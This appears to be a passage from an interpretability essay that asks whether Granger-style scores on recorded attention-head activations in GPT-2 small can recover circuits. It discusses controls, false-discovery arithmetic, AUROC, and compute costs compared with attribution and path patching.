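| Pair A's recordings from one text with B's from another | Both the link and the shared text | The estimate is biased |
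| Score later layers as causes of earlier ones, on text the model did not write | Any possible link | The text alone can produce the score |
| Cut the link from A to B and record the same prompts again | That link only | Something other than the link produces the score |
| Randomise the network's weights | Everything learned | The score doesn't depend on training |

Shuffling texts is the easiest control and the least informative, because it removes the common driver along with the link from A to B. A better control is to cut the link by replacing A's output with its average, only in B's input, and then recalculate the score. Using an intervention is fine when the aim is to check an observational method.

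The Granger score should also predict the effects of interventions better than simpler measures do. If it doesn't, the time lag adds nothing. Two such measures are the plain correlation between two heads and the distance between their layers. A third, which uses only the weights, is the size of the product of the matrix through which A writes to the residual stream and the matrix through which B reads from it. Comparing pairs from the same two layers would keep layer position from explaining the result, as it may have in the synergistic-core study.

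The analyst should choose the lags and the threshold on one set of prompts and test them on another, preferably with different sentence patterns. We would judge the results against path patching, measuring the change in B's output to test for connection and the change in the model's answer to test for relevance.

Patching results are estimates too. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a way to calculate confidence intervals that stay valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops early. In GPT-2 small, versions of the indirect-object circuit with 3 to 13 heads all recovered an average of 96 or 97 per cent of the logit difference. Between 102 and 118 prompts were enough to establish that each recovers at least 90 per cent. Asiaee adds that this solves only the problem of estimation, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the circuit is the right explanation.

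### How many reported links would be real?

Even a test that works as intended can produce a misleading circuit diagram if real links are rare. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each gives 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 possible links.

Suppose that 100 of these links are real. The test detects 80 per cent of real links and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the others:

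true links reported: 100 × 0.80 = 80,
false links reported: 9,404 × 0.05 ≈ 470.

Of the 550 reported links, only about 15 per cent are real.

AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, would hide this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this test has an AUROC of about 0.96, which looks excellent. Researchers should therefore also report what share of the links in the final diagram are real.

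The standard correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so a link needs a p-value below about 0.000005. This limits the chance of reporting any false link to 5 per cent. But with the same data and one lag, the test would find only about 4 of the 100 real links. Finding 80 again would take nearly four times as much data.

This correction would have been enough for the salmon results, which were due to chance. It doesn't help with common drivers, because the false links they create become more significant as the data grow. Suppose shared text makes a tenth of the unconnected pairs predictive. With enough data, all 100 real links and about 940 false ones will pass the test, so fewer than 10 per cent of the links that pass will be real.

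Reporting 550 candidates could still be useful if somebody then patches each one, because that would recover 80 real links with 550 experiments instead of 9,504. Whether this is worth doing depends on what other methods could produce such a list.

### What would observation save?

The main competitor is attribution patching. The table compares the number of times each method has to run GPT-2 small for every prompt.

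| Method | Runs per prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 1 forward | How well one head predicts another |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | Estimated effect of every link on the answer |
| Ablating each head separately | 133 forward | Total effect of each head on all later heads |
| Path patching each pair | At least 9,506 forward | Effect of one link at a time |

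A backward run takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one, so attribution patching takes about four times as much as recording. The true ratio may be smaller, since analyzing the recordings also requires fitting thousands of regressions. For a model of this size, even the 133 runs take little computation.

Attribution patching isn't always accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared it with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects. They still picked out most of the important links, and Syed and colleagues recommend using them to shrink the network before running ACDC on what remains.

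Saving computation matters more in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would require a separate run. They use attribution patching to rank the components and then patch them exactly, starting with the highest ranked. The ranking can miss a component if attention is saturated, or if its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Recalculating the attention weights largely fixes the first problem and takes less computation than two extra forward runs.

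Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of low-ranked components, which gives a probable upper limit on the size of any effect they missed. An analyst could run the same check on a shortlist made from Granger scores. But using Granger scores would save only three-quarters of an already small amount of compute, so the shortlist would have to be about as good as one from attribution patching to be worthwhile, and no one seems to have tested whether it is.

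Another advantage of recordings is that an analyst can collect them before deciding which behaviour to study. Attribution patching requires the analyst to choose a corrupted prompt and an outcome measure first.

### When recordings are all there is

Sometimes researchers cannot intervene. A company might share stored activations with outside researchers but keep the weights private. A developer might have deleted an old model, or a model's intermediate versions, and kept only the logs. Some experimental chips compute with physical signals that engineers can measure but not set precisely. These cases are uncommon, because whoever recorded the activations was running the model and could usually have edited it too.

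In such cases, the most useful recordings are those in which dropout or token sampling introduced random variation. Without either, the analyst can report which links are consistent with the recordings and which components never varied, and leave open which of the remaining explanations is correct.

Observation is also enough when the claim is only about prediction. Suppose a company wants a warning whenever its model is about to refuse a request. If activations in layer 10 reliably precede refusals, an alarm based on them will work whether or not layer 10 causes the refusals. The alarm may stop working if users write different kinds of prompts or the company retrains the model, so the company has to keep checking it against actual refusals.
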